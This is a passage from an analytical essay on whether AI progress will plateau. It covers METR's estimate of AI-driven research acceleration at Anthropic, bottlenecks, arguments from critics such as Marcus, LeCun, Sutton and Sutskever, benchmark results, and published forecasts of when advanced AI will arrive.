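METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess, which it describes as very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If that share applies to the 1.9x figure, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7x. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

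Employees' own estimates are consistent with a large effect but hard to interpret. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them little thought and because a speed-up for individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. For example, if half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, making everything else 12 times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

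Self-reported gains elsewhere are smaller. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. METR gave tentative reasons to doubt the size of these gains, but the direction of change matches the Anthropic data.

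Code output is a more objective measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), the lead researcher on METR's original time-horizon paper, asked what the figure would imply if a line of code were as useful as before 2025. Under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output in every model he tried. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. The assumption that a line of code is as useful as before is doubtful, because an agent can easily write more lines than a person would to do the same job.

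#### A delayed benefit from reinforcement learning?

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's discussion thread that began in 2024, offers a different explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Scores on the public ECI show that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount about a year later. Each company sped up once, rather than the whole frontier doubling its pace twice, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

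Coding agents in 2024 were too weak to explain OpenAI's speed-up, and Epoch AI attributes the faster progress to reasoning models. A company can therefore double its pace without much research automation. This would also explain why METR's figure was lower when it included all developers, since OpenAI's speed-up had already raised the earlier rate.

Rodriguez responds to such objections in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* by arguing that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This isn't very persuasive against nostalgebraist, because OpenAI's faster pace has also lasted, for about two years. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily too, yet the company's internal capability index has risen only a little faster than the public trend.

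METR's better answer is that some of Anthropic's growth rates seem to have increased again recently, which a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning would not obviously cause. METR also had access to Anthropic's records of algorithmic gains, unlike nostalgebraist. The acceleration at Anthropic is therefore probably real, and AI probably contributed to it, but outsiders have little basis for judging whether AI accounts for 80% of it or 30%.

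### Bottlenecks and redactions

METR looked for anything that might stop further progress over the next 12 months and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It is not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR also found no strong diminishing returns, so it sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further.

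Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions affected them. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

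Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that an exact account of the causes would be commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he finds it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. His reason for secrecy is plausible, but it means readers have to trust two organisations, one of which was about to sell shares, for the most important finding about future limits.

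### What the assessment changes about the loop

Davidson is fairly sure of one conclusion that people drew from the report, that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is less sure of the other, that progress would then keep accelerating on fixed compute, because that depends on the strength of all three stages of the loop.

He is now much more optimistic about how much labour better models can supply, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have greatly increased the amount of useful research labour. He has changed his mind less about how much improvement each unit of research effort brings. Part of the recent progress may have come from research getting easier, as it did when reinforcement learning opened up a new set of gains. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up has more reason to accept this explanation, because something else must have caused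 it.

Experiment compute remains the main uncertainty. Some economists think research can grow no faster than its scarcest input. Growth in compute has not accelerated, so on that view extra labour should have made little difference. Davidson thinks Anthropic's speed-up rules out this strong version of the view, and he is right if AI caused most of that speed-up.

A milder bottleneck could still be close. Suppose AI has raised Anthropic's research pace to 1.72x by saving labour, without speeding up experiments. Waiting for experiments could then have taken up at most 58% of the original research time (1/1.72). If it took up 40%, even unlimited labour could raise the pace only to 2.5x, and Anthropic would already have made almost half of that gain. AI could raise the limit by designing experiments that need less compute, but nobody has published good data on how often it does.

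Davidson also worries about algorithms that help only at larger scale. If these have driven much of past progress, as the experiments with older network designs suggest, even an unlimited supply of researchers would achieve less once training runs stopped growing. He counts METR's failure to find a bottleneck as evidence against this concern, although Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period METR studied.

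Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson thinks the evidence for accelerating progress is real but not overwhelming, and that it "could go either way". Even without a self-reinforcing loop, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

### How much slower compute growth automation could offset

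Automation could prevent a plateau without causing an explosion if it replaced the gains that would disappear when other inputs stopped growing. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If budgets then grew only as fast as the economy, training compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year. To keep effective compute growing 15-fold, efficiency would have to improve about 9.6-fold a year. Two years of improvement at the old rate come to ninefold, so automation would have to make algorithmic progress slightly more than twice as fast.

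That calculation assumes algorithms would otherwise keep improving at the old rate. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model of a compute slowdown, slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress to 28% of its earlier pace. Efficiency would then improve only about 1.4-fold a year, and automation would have to speed up that improvement more than sevenfold.

METR's figures allow a rough comparison if we assume that the AECI rises by the same amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute, and that Anthropic's training compute has kept growing fivefold a year. Compute growth would then not explain any of the acceleration, so for the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, everything else must be improving about 3.2 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, its contribution alone would make algorithmic progress about 2.8 times as fast. This is more than the twofold speed-up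 needed in the first case but much less than the sevenfold speed-up needed in the second.

AI agents that do research also need chips, which a developer with a fixed supply would have to take from experiments or paying customers. Anthropic achieved its speed-up while its compute was growing and it could pay for more agents. The same agents might contribute less at a company that had lost its funding.

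This evidence most weakens the argument that a shortage of human researchers will cause a plateau. On the figures in the previous section, algorithmic progress could fall to half its pace within about two years if the number of human researchers stopped growing. Such a slowdown becomes much less likely if AI can supply a growing share of the labour, even if, as Bloom and colleagues argue, ideas are getting harder to find.

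The arguments about compute and money are much stronger. METR's search for bottlenecks covers only the period to about November 2027, while most of the limits on chips, electricity and spending would take effect between 2027 and 2030. Research automation can delay or soften a slowdown from those limits, but it has not yet had to do so.

There is also little evidence here about progress on work that is hard to check, because the AECI mostly leaves such work out. Research includes a lot of it, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant, with some signs that it will soon contribute more on its own. McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself. Until it can, people will still do part of the work of improving AI, and their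 speed will limit how quickly it improves.

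## Whether current methods lack something that scale cannot supply

Several prominent researchers think AI will stall however much compute, data and money developers have, because current methods lack some basic ability, but they disagree about which one. Later systems have overcome most of the specific failures these critics named, though often through new methods as well as scale. Models still have two broader weaknesses. They are unreliable, and they don't keep learning after release.

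### Marcus on reliability and reasoning

The psychologist Gary Marcus has been predicting a wall for longer than almost anyone else. In *Deep Learning*, a paper from January 2018, he wrote that deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, "may well be approaching a wall", and added that he had anticipated this in 2012. MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) counts ten problems with deep learning in the paper, including its need for large amounts of data and poor generalisation.

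*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus's best-known essay on the subject, argues that neural networks recognise patterns, which is good enough when mistakes do little harm, but that they fail on cases unlike their training data. One network labelled an apple an iPod because a piece of paper in front of it had "iPod" written on it. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies.

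Marcus thinks the missing ability is *symbol manipulation*, which means applying explicit rules to variables. A program that calculates x = y + 2 is right for every value of y, including values it has never processed. A network that learns from examples only approximates the rule, and may be wrong for unfamiliar values. Marcus's evidence included a 2021 NetHack competition, where a purely symbolic program beat the best neural networks by 3 to 1. NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game.

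Marcus doubted that scale would help because scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, and he does not think that predicting words well implies comprehension. He also cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He favours hybrid systems. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he compared language models to fast, reflexive thinking and classical AI to slow deliberation, and said that human minds combine the two.

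If a purely neural system became reliable on unfamiliar problems as it grew, that would be evidence against Marcus's view. This is now hard to test, because most leading systems can write and run code, and running code is symbol manipulation. In 2025 Marcus claimed that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated hybrid AI because they use code in this way.

### LeCun on learning from text

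Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was among those who publicly mocked the 2022 essay, as Marcus (2025) recalls in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. But he also thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence, and he left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that develops an alternative.

In his view, language models lack a *world model*, an internal simulation that predicts the consequences of possible actions and so makes planning possible. More text should not help much, because writers leave out what every reader already knows from living in the physical world. LeCun supports this with a rough calculation. A dataset of 30 trillion tokens contains about 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child has received:

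16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A small child has therefore taken in about as much data through the eyes as a very large language model gets from text. But most of what reaches the eye repeats what arrived a moment earlier, and children who are born blind still learn to reason about the world. LeCun replies that without some repetition in its data, a system couldn't learn to predict. He may be right, but the calculation doesn't identify anything a model cannot learn from text.

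The clearest evidence against LeCun would be a system that learned mostly from text and could plan unfamiliar physical tasks as well as a person. His argument now has to cover images too, since many leading models train on them. LeCun thinks that predicting every pixel wastes effort on unpredictable details, so his networks predict abstract descriptions of what comes next. In 2025 his colleagues at Meta reported that one such network, V-JEPA 2, could plan simple actions for robot arms, such as picking up objects, in laboratories it had not trained on. It had learned from over a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings. The result is promising for his approach but doesn't show that other approaches will fail.

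### Sutton on learning from experience

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects to language models' dependence on what people have written, not to scale itself. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that exploit growing computation have repeatedly outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. He expects language models to be outperformed in the same way.

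In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models learn what a person would say, whereas animals learn what happens when they act. He thinks a model without a goal in the world has no standard by which its answer can be wrong. A larger model would imitate people more accurately but still lack that standard.

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks answers part of this objection, because the model gets a goal and sees results. But that training normally ends before release, and the model's parameters then stay fixed. A user can correct the same mistake every day without changing them. Continuing to train the model after release may not solve this. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sutton, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks. With standard methods, the networks gradually lost their ability to learn, until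 they did no better than a network with very few layers. Resetting a small number of little-used units at regular intervals prevented this. The networks were far smaller than language models, and the simple remedy suggests that the problem may be solvable.

Developers currently get round it by letting an agent keep notes and reread them later. This works until the notes exceed what the model can process at once. A new employee who reads and hears 20,000 words a day at work would take in a million tokens, the limit for GPT-5.6 Sol, in about eight weeks. Summarizing the notes would shorten them but leave out details that might matter later. Sutton would be wrong if an agent that keeps notes improved as much over six months in a job as a good new employee does.

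### Sutskever on generalisation

A year after he said that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, Ilya Sutskever told Patel in an interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He used this to explain why they do so well on tests but disappoint at work. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best competitors in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and does well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and he thinks current models are like the first, only more so.

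The amounts of data involved support him. Researchers who study language learning estimate that children hear up to 100 million words by about age 13. DeepSeek trained its latest model on 33 trillion tokens, or very roughly 250,000 times as many words. The data-saving methods that Kim and colleagues tested had about the same effect as five times the data, so they would close very little of this gap.

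One reply is that evolution prepared people to learn, as pretraining prepares a model. Sutskever accepts this for sight and movement. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and evolution had no time to prepare them for either, so he thinks people have a better way of learning than models do.

Sutskever calls the period from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and the next five years an age of scaling, and he thinks the field is now returning to research with much bigger computers. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI. He expects current methods to keep improving for some time and then peter out, though he thinks AI companies could still earn enormous revenue after that. He guessed that a system that learns as well as a person would take 5 to 20 years. Of these critics, he comes closest to forecasting a plateau. He would be wrong if models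 trained on mathematics and code improved almost as quickly in subjects where they had no such training, or if larger models needed far fewer examples to learn a new skill.

### What surveys and panels have asked

Many researchers share the critics' doubts about scale. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 60% also expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like reasoning to be symbolic, a view close to Marcus's.

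It is unclear how many people the 76% represents. The survey had 475 participants, but they could choose which themes to answer. Only 36% of them, or about 170 people, answered the questions in *AI Perception vs. Reality*, another chapter of the same report. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% represents about 130 people. Those who answered may also have had stronger opinions on the subject than those who skipped it.

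The question was also about whether current approaches could produce AGI, not how quickly they would improve. A respondent could think that current methods will never produce AGI but will improve rapidly for another ten years. "Current approaches" is ambiguous too. AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new, and respondents may have disagreed about whether such models were scaled-up versions of existing methods. Other parts of the survey had similar limits. For example, AAAI (2025) found that 75% agreed that "the lack of rigor in evaluating AI systems is impeding AI research progress", but this doesn't show how much they thought it slowed progress.

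The other recent assessment is the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published in November 2026. Stanford University runs the study, in which a panel of experts answers the same 12 questions every five years. In the 2021 edition, the question most relevant to a plateau was "What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?"

The new AI100 report has conclusions that support each side, and Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, reproduces the main ones. The first is that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute. The last is that if the current pace is sustained, the next five years should surprise people as much as the past five did. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says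 scaling is running out of road*, is stronger than the first conclusion and leaves out the last. The panel expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning to drive the next phase, which would be a change of method. Neither AAAI nor AI100 asked experts whether they expected a plateau.

Past panels have also been too cautious. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) announces a talk by the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, on why the field's insiders underestimated how far scaling would go.

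### What happened to the limits critics named

The best way to check these arguments is to compare specific claimed limits with what later systems did. Some of the clearest tests are visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, which the researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new case. Chollet wanted to measure how well a system learns something new, and he thought memorising more data would help little with the puzzles.

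| Limit | Who named it or set the test | What later systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday common sense (grape juice) | Marcus and Davis, 2020 | Current models handle such stories easily |
| Knowing that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | LeCun, January 2022 | Chatbots could answer this by 2023 |
| Inferring a rule from a few examples (ARC-AGI-1) | Chollet, 2019 | 0% in 2020, 5% in 2024, 98% in 2026 |
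| Working out an unfamiliar game without instructions (ARC-AGI-3) | ARC Prize, March 2026 | Under 1% in March, 63% in September |
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | Epoch AI, July 2025 | About 5% at launch, 98% in September 2026 |
| Continual learning | Sutton and AAAI's panel, 2025 | Still missing |
| Reliability | Marcus, 2022 | Better, but still a serious problem |

The first two rows are weak evidence because both examples became well known, so later models may have been trained on text about them. Still, LeCun had predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn about the table example from text.

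The mathematics and puzzle tests are more convincing because their makers keep many of the problems private. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao thought AI would be unable to solve its hardest problems for "several years at least". Less than two years later, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of a harder set, though Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems in the meantime.

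Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that people can complete in full, depends on the software around the model. Astra scored 63% in the standard set-up but almost 100% with OpenAI software that helped it manage what it had seen earlier in the game. Poor memory management was therefore one of the model's main limitations. This gives some support to Sutton, although ordinary software was enough to fix the problem in this case.

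#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. According to the AI100 panel, many people had considered mathematics beyond AI's reach.

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the theorem stated in a file, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out that it can't confirm that this theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. Outsiders checked that separately within a day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched the theorem to the standard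 statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and that separate programs validated the proof. On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Their certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims to have proved a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

The proof is therefore very probably correct, but James Maynard, a Fields medallist, said that no human fully understands it yet. The original ran to about 17 million lines, and thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has used Claude to cut it to 76,000. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped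 Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

A model that helps to prove a theorem after more than 160 years of failed attempts is doing much more than repeating patterns in its training data, which counts heavily against the claim that language models can't cope with novelty. But the conditions were favourable. Alpöge chose the approach, which built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar result in a simpler setting, though he says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Lean could also reject every mistake. Marcus can point out that a neural network paired with a symbolic proof checker is the kind of hybrid he has recommended. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result from September is also mathematical, and Hindustan Times describes it as a version of the problem with an outside force acting on the fluid.

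### Weaknesses that persist

AAAI's panel listed long-term planning, continual learning and memory of past events among the gaps in current systems. Planning has clearly improved since then, judging by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Continual learning has not progressed as much. Notes and longer inputs help an agent within a project, but leading models still don't routinely update their parameters based on the work they do.

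Reliability has improved more slowly than peak ability. In OpenAI's records of real research tasks, the length of task that its agents could complete 80% of the time hardly changed during 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that models scored 60% to 90% on tests in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Even at 90%, one answer in ten is wrong, so someone has to check them all. The same report found that the best model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. These results predate the models of summer and autumn 2026, which may do better.

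More ability doesn't always make a model more useful. In *AI #197*, Thezvi judged OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to be more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways. This is one blogger's impression, but together with models' poor results on METR's judgement tasks, it fits a prediction by Marcus that has held up better than his warnings of a wall. In February 2025, he argued that reasoning models would help mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified data, and would struggle with open-ended problems in the real world.

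### Do critics keep redefining the missing ability?

People who expect progress to continue often complain that when a model passes a critic's test, the critic names a harder one. Chollet's puzzles are now in their third version, and Marcus no longer relies on stories about grape juice. The complaint is fair about individual examples. If a critic presents a failure as proof of a basic limit and the next model gets it right, the critic should not only drop the example but also become less confident that the limit exists.

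The charge that critics keep moving the goalposts is less fair when applied to their main arguments. Marcus named poor generalisation in 2018 and unreliability in 2022, and was still complaining about unreliability in 2025. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI would have arrived once nobody could create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, making harder tests is a way to find out what is still missing. But a word like "reliability" sets no threshold, so a critic could still call a model unreliable if its error rate fell from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%. A useful prediction would name a task, an error rate and a date.

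Critics reasonably reply that progress continued because developers took their advice and found new methods. On ARC-AGI-1, scores rose only from 0% to 5% over several years as models grew larger, but an early version of o3, which had learned to reason at length, reached 76% within months. OpenAI's base models also improved little at predicting text between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The belief in 2022 that bigger pretraining runs would be enough proved wrong over the next three years.

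But the methods that worked were mostly additions to the language models that critics considered a dead end. o3 was still a Transformer that had learned from human text, and reinforcement learning was decades old. Developers did not need LeCun's world models or Sutton's continual learning to get this far, although their use of code and proof checkers lends Marcus some support. The critics were right that something was missing, but they seem to have overestimated how hard it would be to find.

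Whether progress plateaus depends more on how hard new methods are to find than on whether the field needs them. A missing idea that researchers find within two years causes no plateau. Reasoning may have been unusually easy to add, though, because models could already write out intermediate steps and programs could check the answers. Learning on the job has neither advantage, since networks tend to forget old tasks when they learn new ones, a problem known since the late 1980s, and an agent at work rarely gets a quick, clear score. If Sutskever's guess of 5 to 20 years is right, this gap could outlast the rapid growth in compute that could help developers make up for it.

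## How forecasters weigh the evidence

Current forecasts for AI that can do almost any intellectual work range from 2027 to about 2050. Few give an explicit probability for a plateau. Most estimate when AI will reach some milestone, so the possibility of a plateau affects them only by making a late date, or no date at all, more likely. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about bottlenecks and research automation, and partly because they define the milestone differently.

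### The main methods

The simplest method is to extend a trend. In spring 2026, Todd estimated that something like AGI would arrive in three to four years if recent trends continued, and could arrive in one to two if they accelerated.

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, extrapolates the trend in *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use this trend in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to forecast the arrival of the *Automated Coder*, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder required an uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one then has to grow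 from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

Kokotajlo considered 1.04x roughly the lowest plausible value for current uplift, and Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4x in April. The date depends heavily on which figure is right:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Automated Coder if uplift minus one doubles every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Spring 2030 | Early 2034 |
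| 2x | May 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 4x | September 2027 | Late 2028 |

None of these dates allows for a plateau. If uplift levelled off at 10x, the Automated Coder would never arrive, and forecasters could not predict this from the trend so far.

Some models of the inputs explicitly include a slowdown, such as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model of compute slowdowns and the AI Futures Project's model. The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model included power shortages, delays in building data centres and limits on chip supply, according to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. But a model contains only the bottlenecks its builders thought of, and forecasters have to use judgement to allow for the rest. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.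 This raised his chance of a wait beyond January 2035 from just over 10% to 20%, which probably includes most of his allowance for a plateau.

Surveys ask experts for dates or probabilities and let each expert choose a method. This can capture knowledge that no model contains, but the answers don't show whether a late date reflects an expected plateau, a strict definition of the milestone or caution.

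Forecasting websites such as Metaculus combine the predictions of many people. Their errors cancel only if they are independent, and forecasters who read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes. The median, which is the usual summary, also gives little information about plateaus. If a forecast puts a 30% chance on a milestone not arriving by 2060, the median date is the same whether that 30% represents arrival in 2070 or no arrival at all.

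### Why models built on compute favour the next few years

Suppose a milestone needs up to 10¹⁰ times today's effective compute, and each of the ten tenfold steps has a 10% chance of being the one that suffices. Suppose also that effective compute grows twelvefold a year until the end of 2030 and then at 28% of that pace, as in the compute-slowdown model when budgets grow only with the economy.

| Period | Tenfold steps per year | Probability falling in each year | Total by the end of the period |
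|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 1.08 | 11% | 43% |
| 2031–2040 | 0.30 | 3% | 73% |

The years before 2030 get most of the probability because developers try more new scales in each of them, so no special event is required. The median is spring 2033, but if the milestone hasn't been reached by the end of 2030, the median moves to mid-2040, because each remaining step takes more than three years. AI Futures Project made a similar point about its own model in reply to a reader. When timelines appear to lengthen, the uncertainty spreads over more years, partly because compute and human labour grow more slowly in later years.

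The best-known early model of this kind was Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which estimated the compute needed for transformative AI from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. Her median forecast was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. The weakest part of any such model is its assumed probability distribution over compute requirements. If current methods lack an essential ability, they may fail with any amount of compute, and a forecaster should reserve some probability for that case before distributing the rest.

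### A simple mixture

One way to include a plateau explicitly is to give each possible course of progress a weight. Suppose a forecaster thinks continuation has a 50% chance, a slowdown 30% and a plateau 20%. If the chance of some milestone by 2030 is 60%, 25% and 5% in those cases, the overall chance is:

0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.385, or 38.5%

Continuation supplies 30 of the 38.5 percentage points, so doubling the weight on a plateau to 40% lowers the result much more if the extra weight comes from continuation (to 27.5%) than if it comes from the slowdown (to 34.5%). Two people can also agree on every weight and still give different answers. If one of them thinks the milestone has only a 30% chance even under continuation, that person's total drops to 23.5%. Evidence about a plateau won't resolve their disagreement, because it is about how hard the milestone is.

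The example does not include a scenario in which progress accelerates. If we move 10 percentage points from continuation to an acceleration scenario in which the milestone is 95% likely, the milestone's overall probability rises to 42%.

The mixture also shows how much to update after a missed date. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2030, the chance that progress has plateaued rises only from 20% to 31% (0.2 × 0.95/0.615). Continuation is still slightly more likely, at 33%. Thezvi warns in *AI #194* against treating late arrival as a refutation, because events should come after a well-calibrated forecaster's median about half the time. That is correct, but a forecaster who gave 90% to a date should lose much more credibility when it passes than one who gave 50%.

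Few published exercises attach probabilities to such scenarios, but the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts does. In late 2025 the average expert gave a 28% chance that 2030 would most resemble a slow scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant but not transformative, and a 23% chance that it would most resemble a rapid one. These scenarios describe how capable AI is in 2030, not how fast it is improving, so a plateau at a high level would not count as the slow scenario. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says progress could plausibly slow or plateau by 2030, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically, but it assigns no probabilities.

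### Current forecasts

The shortest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project's November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which uses two milestones. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

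The other forecasts use different definitions. Metaculus has a question on "weakly general" AI, which mainly requires passing a set of language, exam and video-game tests, and another on the first general AI system, which must also direct a robot to assemble a model car. The research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

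| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None stated |
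| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None stated |
| Ord, in *Broad Timelines* | Transformative AI | 2038 | None stated |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Better than top professionals in every such occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 |

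The dates in the table are medians unless they are given as a range or marked "likely". Most of the forecasts predate METR's November assessment of Anthropic, and the AI Impacts survey predates reasoning models.

The 2050 date in the table also represents less than an even chance. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median date only if that happens. The chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 50% of 80%, or 40%. *Superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions, gave a similar date.

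#### What changed in November

METR's assessment was the largest single influence on Lifland and colleagues. They calculate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. Lifland's median forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

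The forecasters used several methods and got similar results. A straight-line extension of recent progress in *research taste*, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does gives late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of uplift gives mid-2028. The runs of the forecasters' model that matched a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 had a median of February 2027.

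The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because much of the data comes from one company. Keeping only the runs that match also means relying on a small set of previously unlikely runs from a model that had just made a bad prediction. Lifland and colleagues call their explanations for that failure highly preliminary and say they published quickly because the topic was urgent.

Their starting figure could easily be too high. METR's staff would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up had been 1.3x. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be only about 1.24x, which is within the 1.15x to 1.3x that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. So the most dramatic change in this year's forecasts depends on an uncertain METR estimate that outsiders can't fully check.

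Some people who also expect fast progress think the update went too far. Thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody tries to slow development.

### Why the answers lie decades apart

Definitions account for a lot of the spread in forecasts. The AI Impacts survey shows this most clearly, because it also asked when every occupation would become fully automatable. The combined answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task better than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so those machines should be able to do every occupation too, and the difference must come largely from how people respond to the wording. Including every occupation also makes the date depend on the one that is hardest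 to automate, and including physical work makes it depend on robots.

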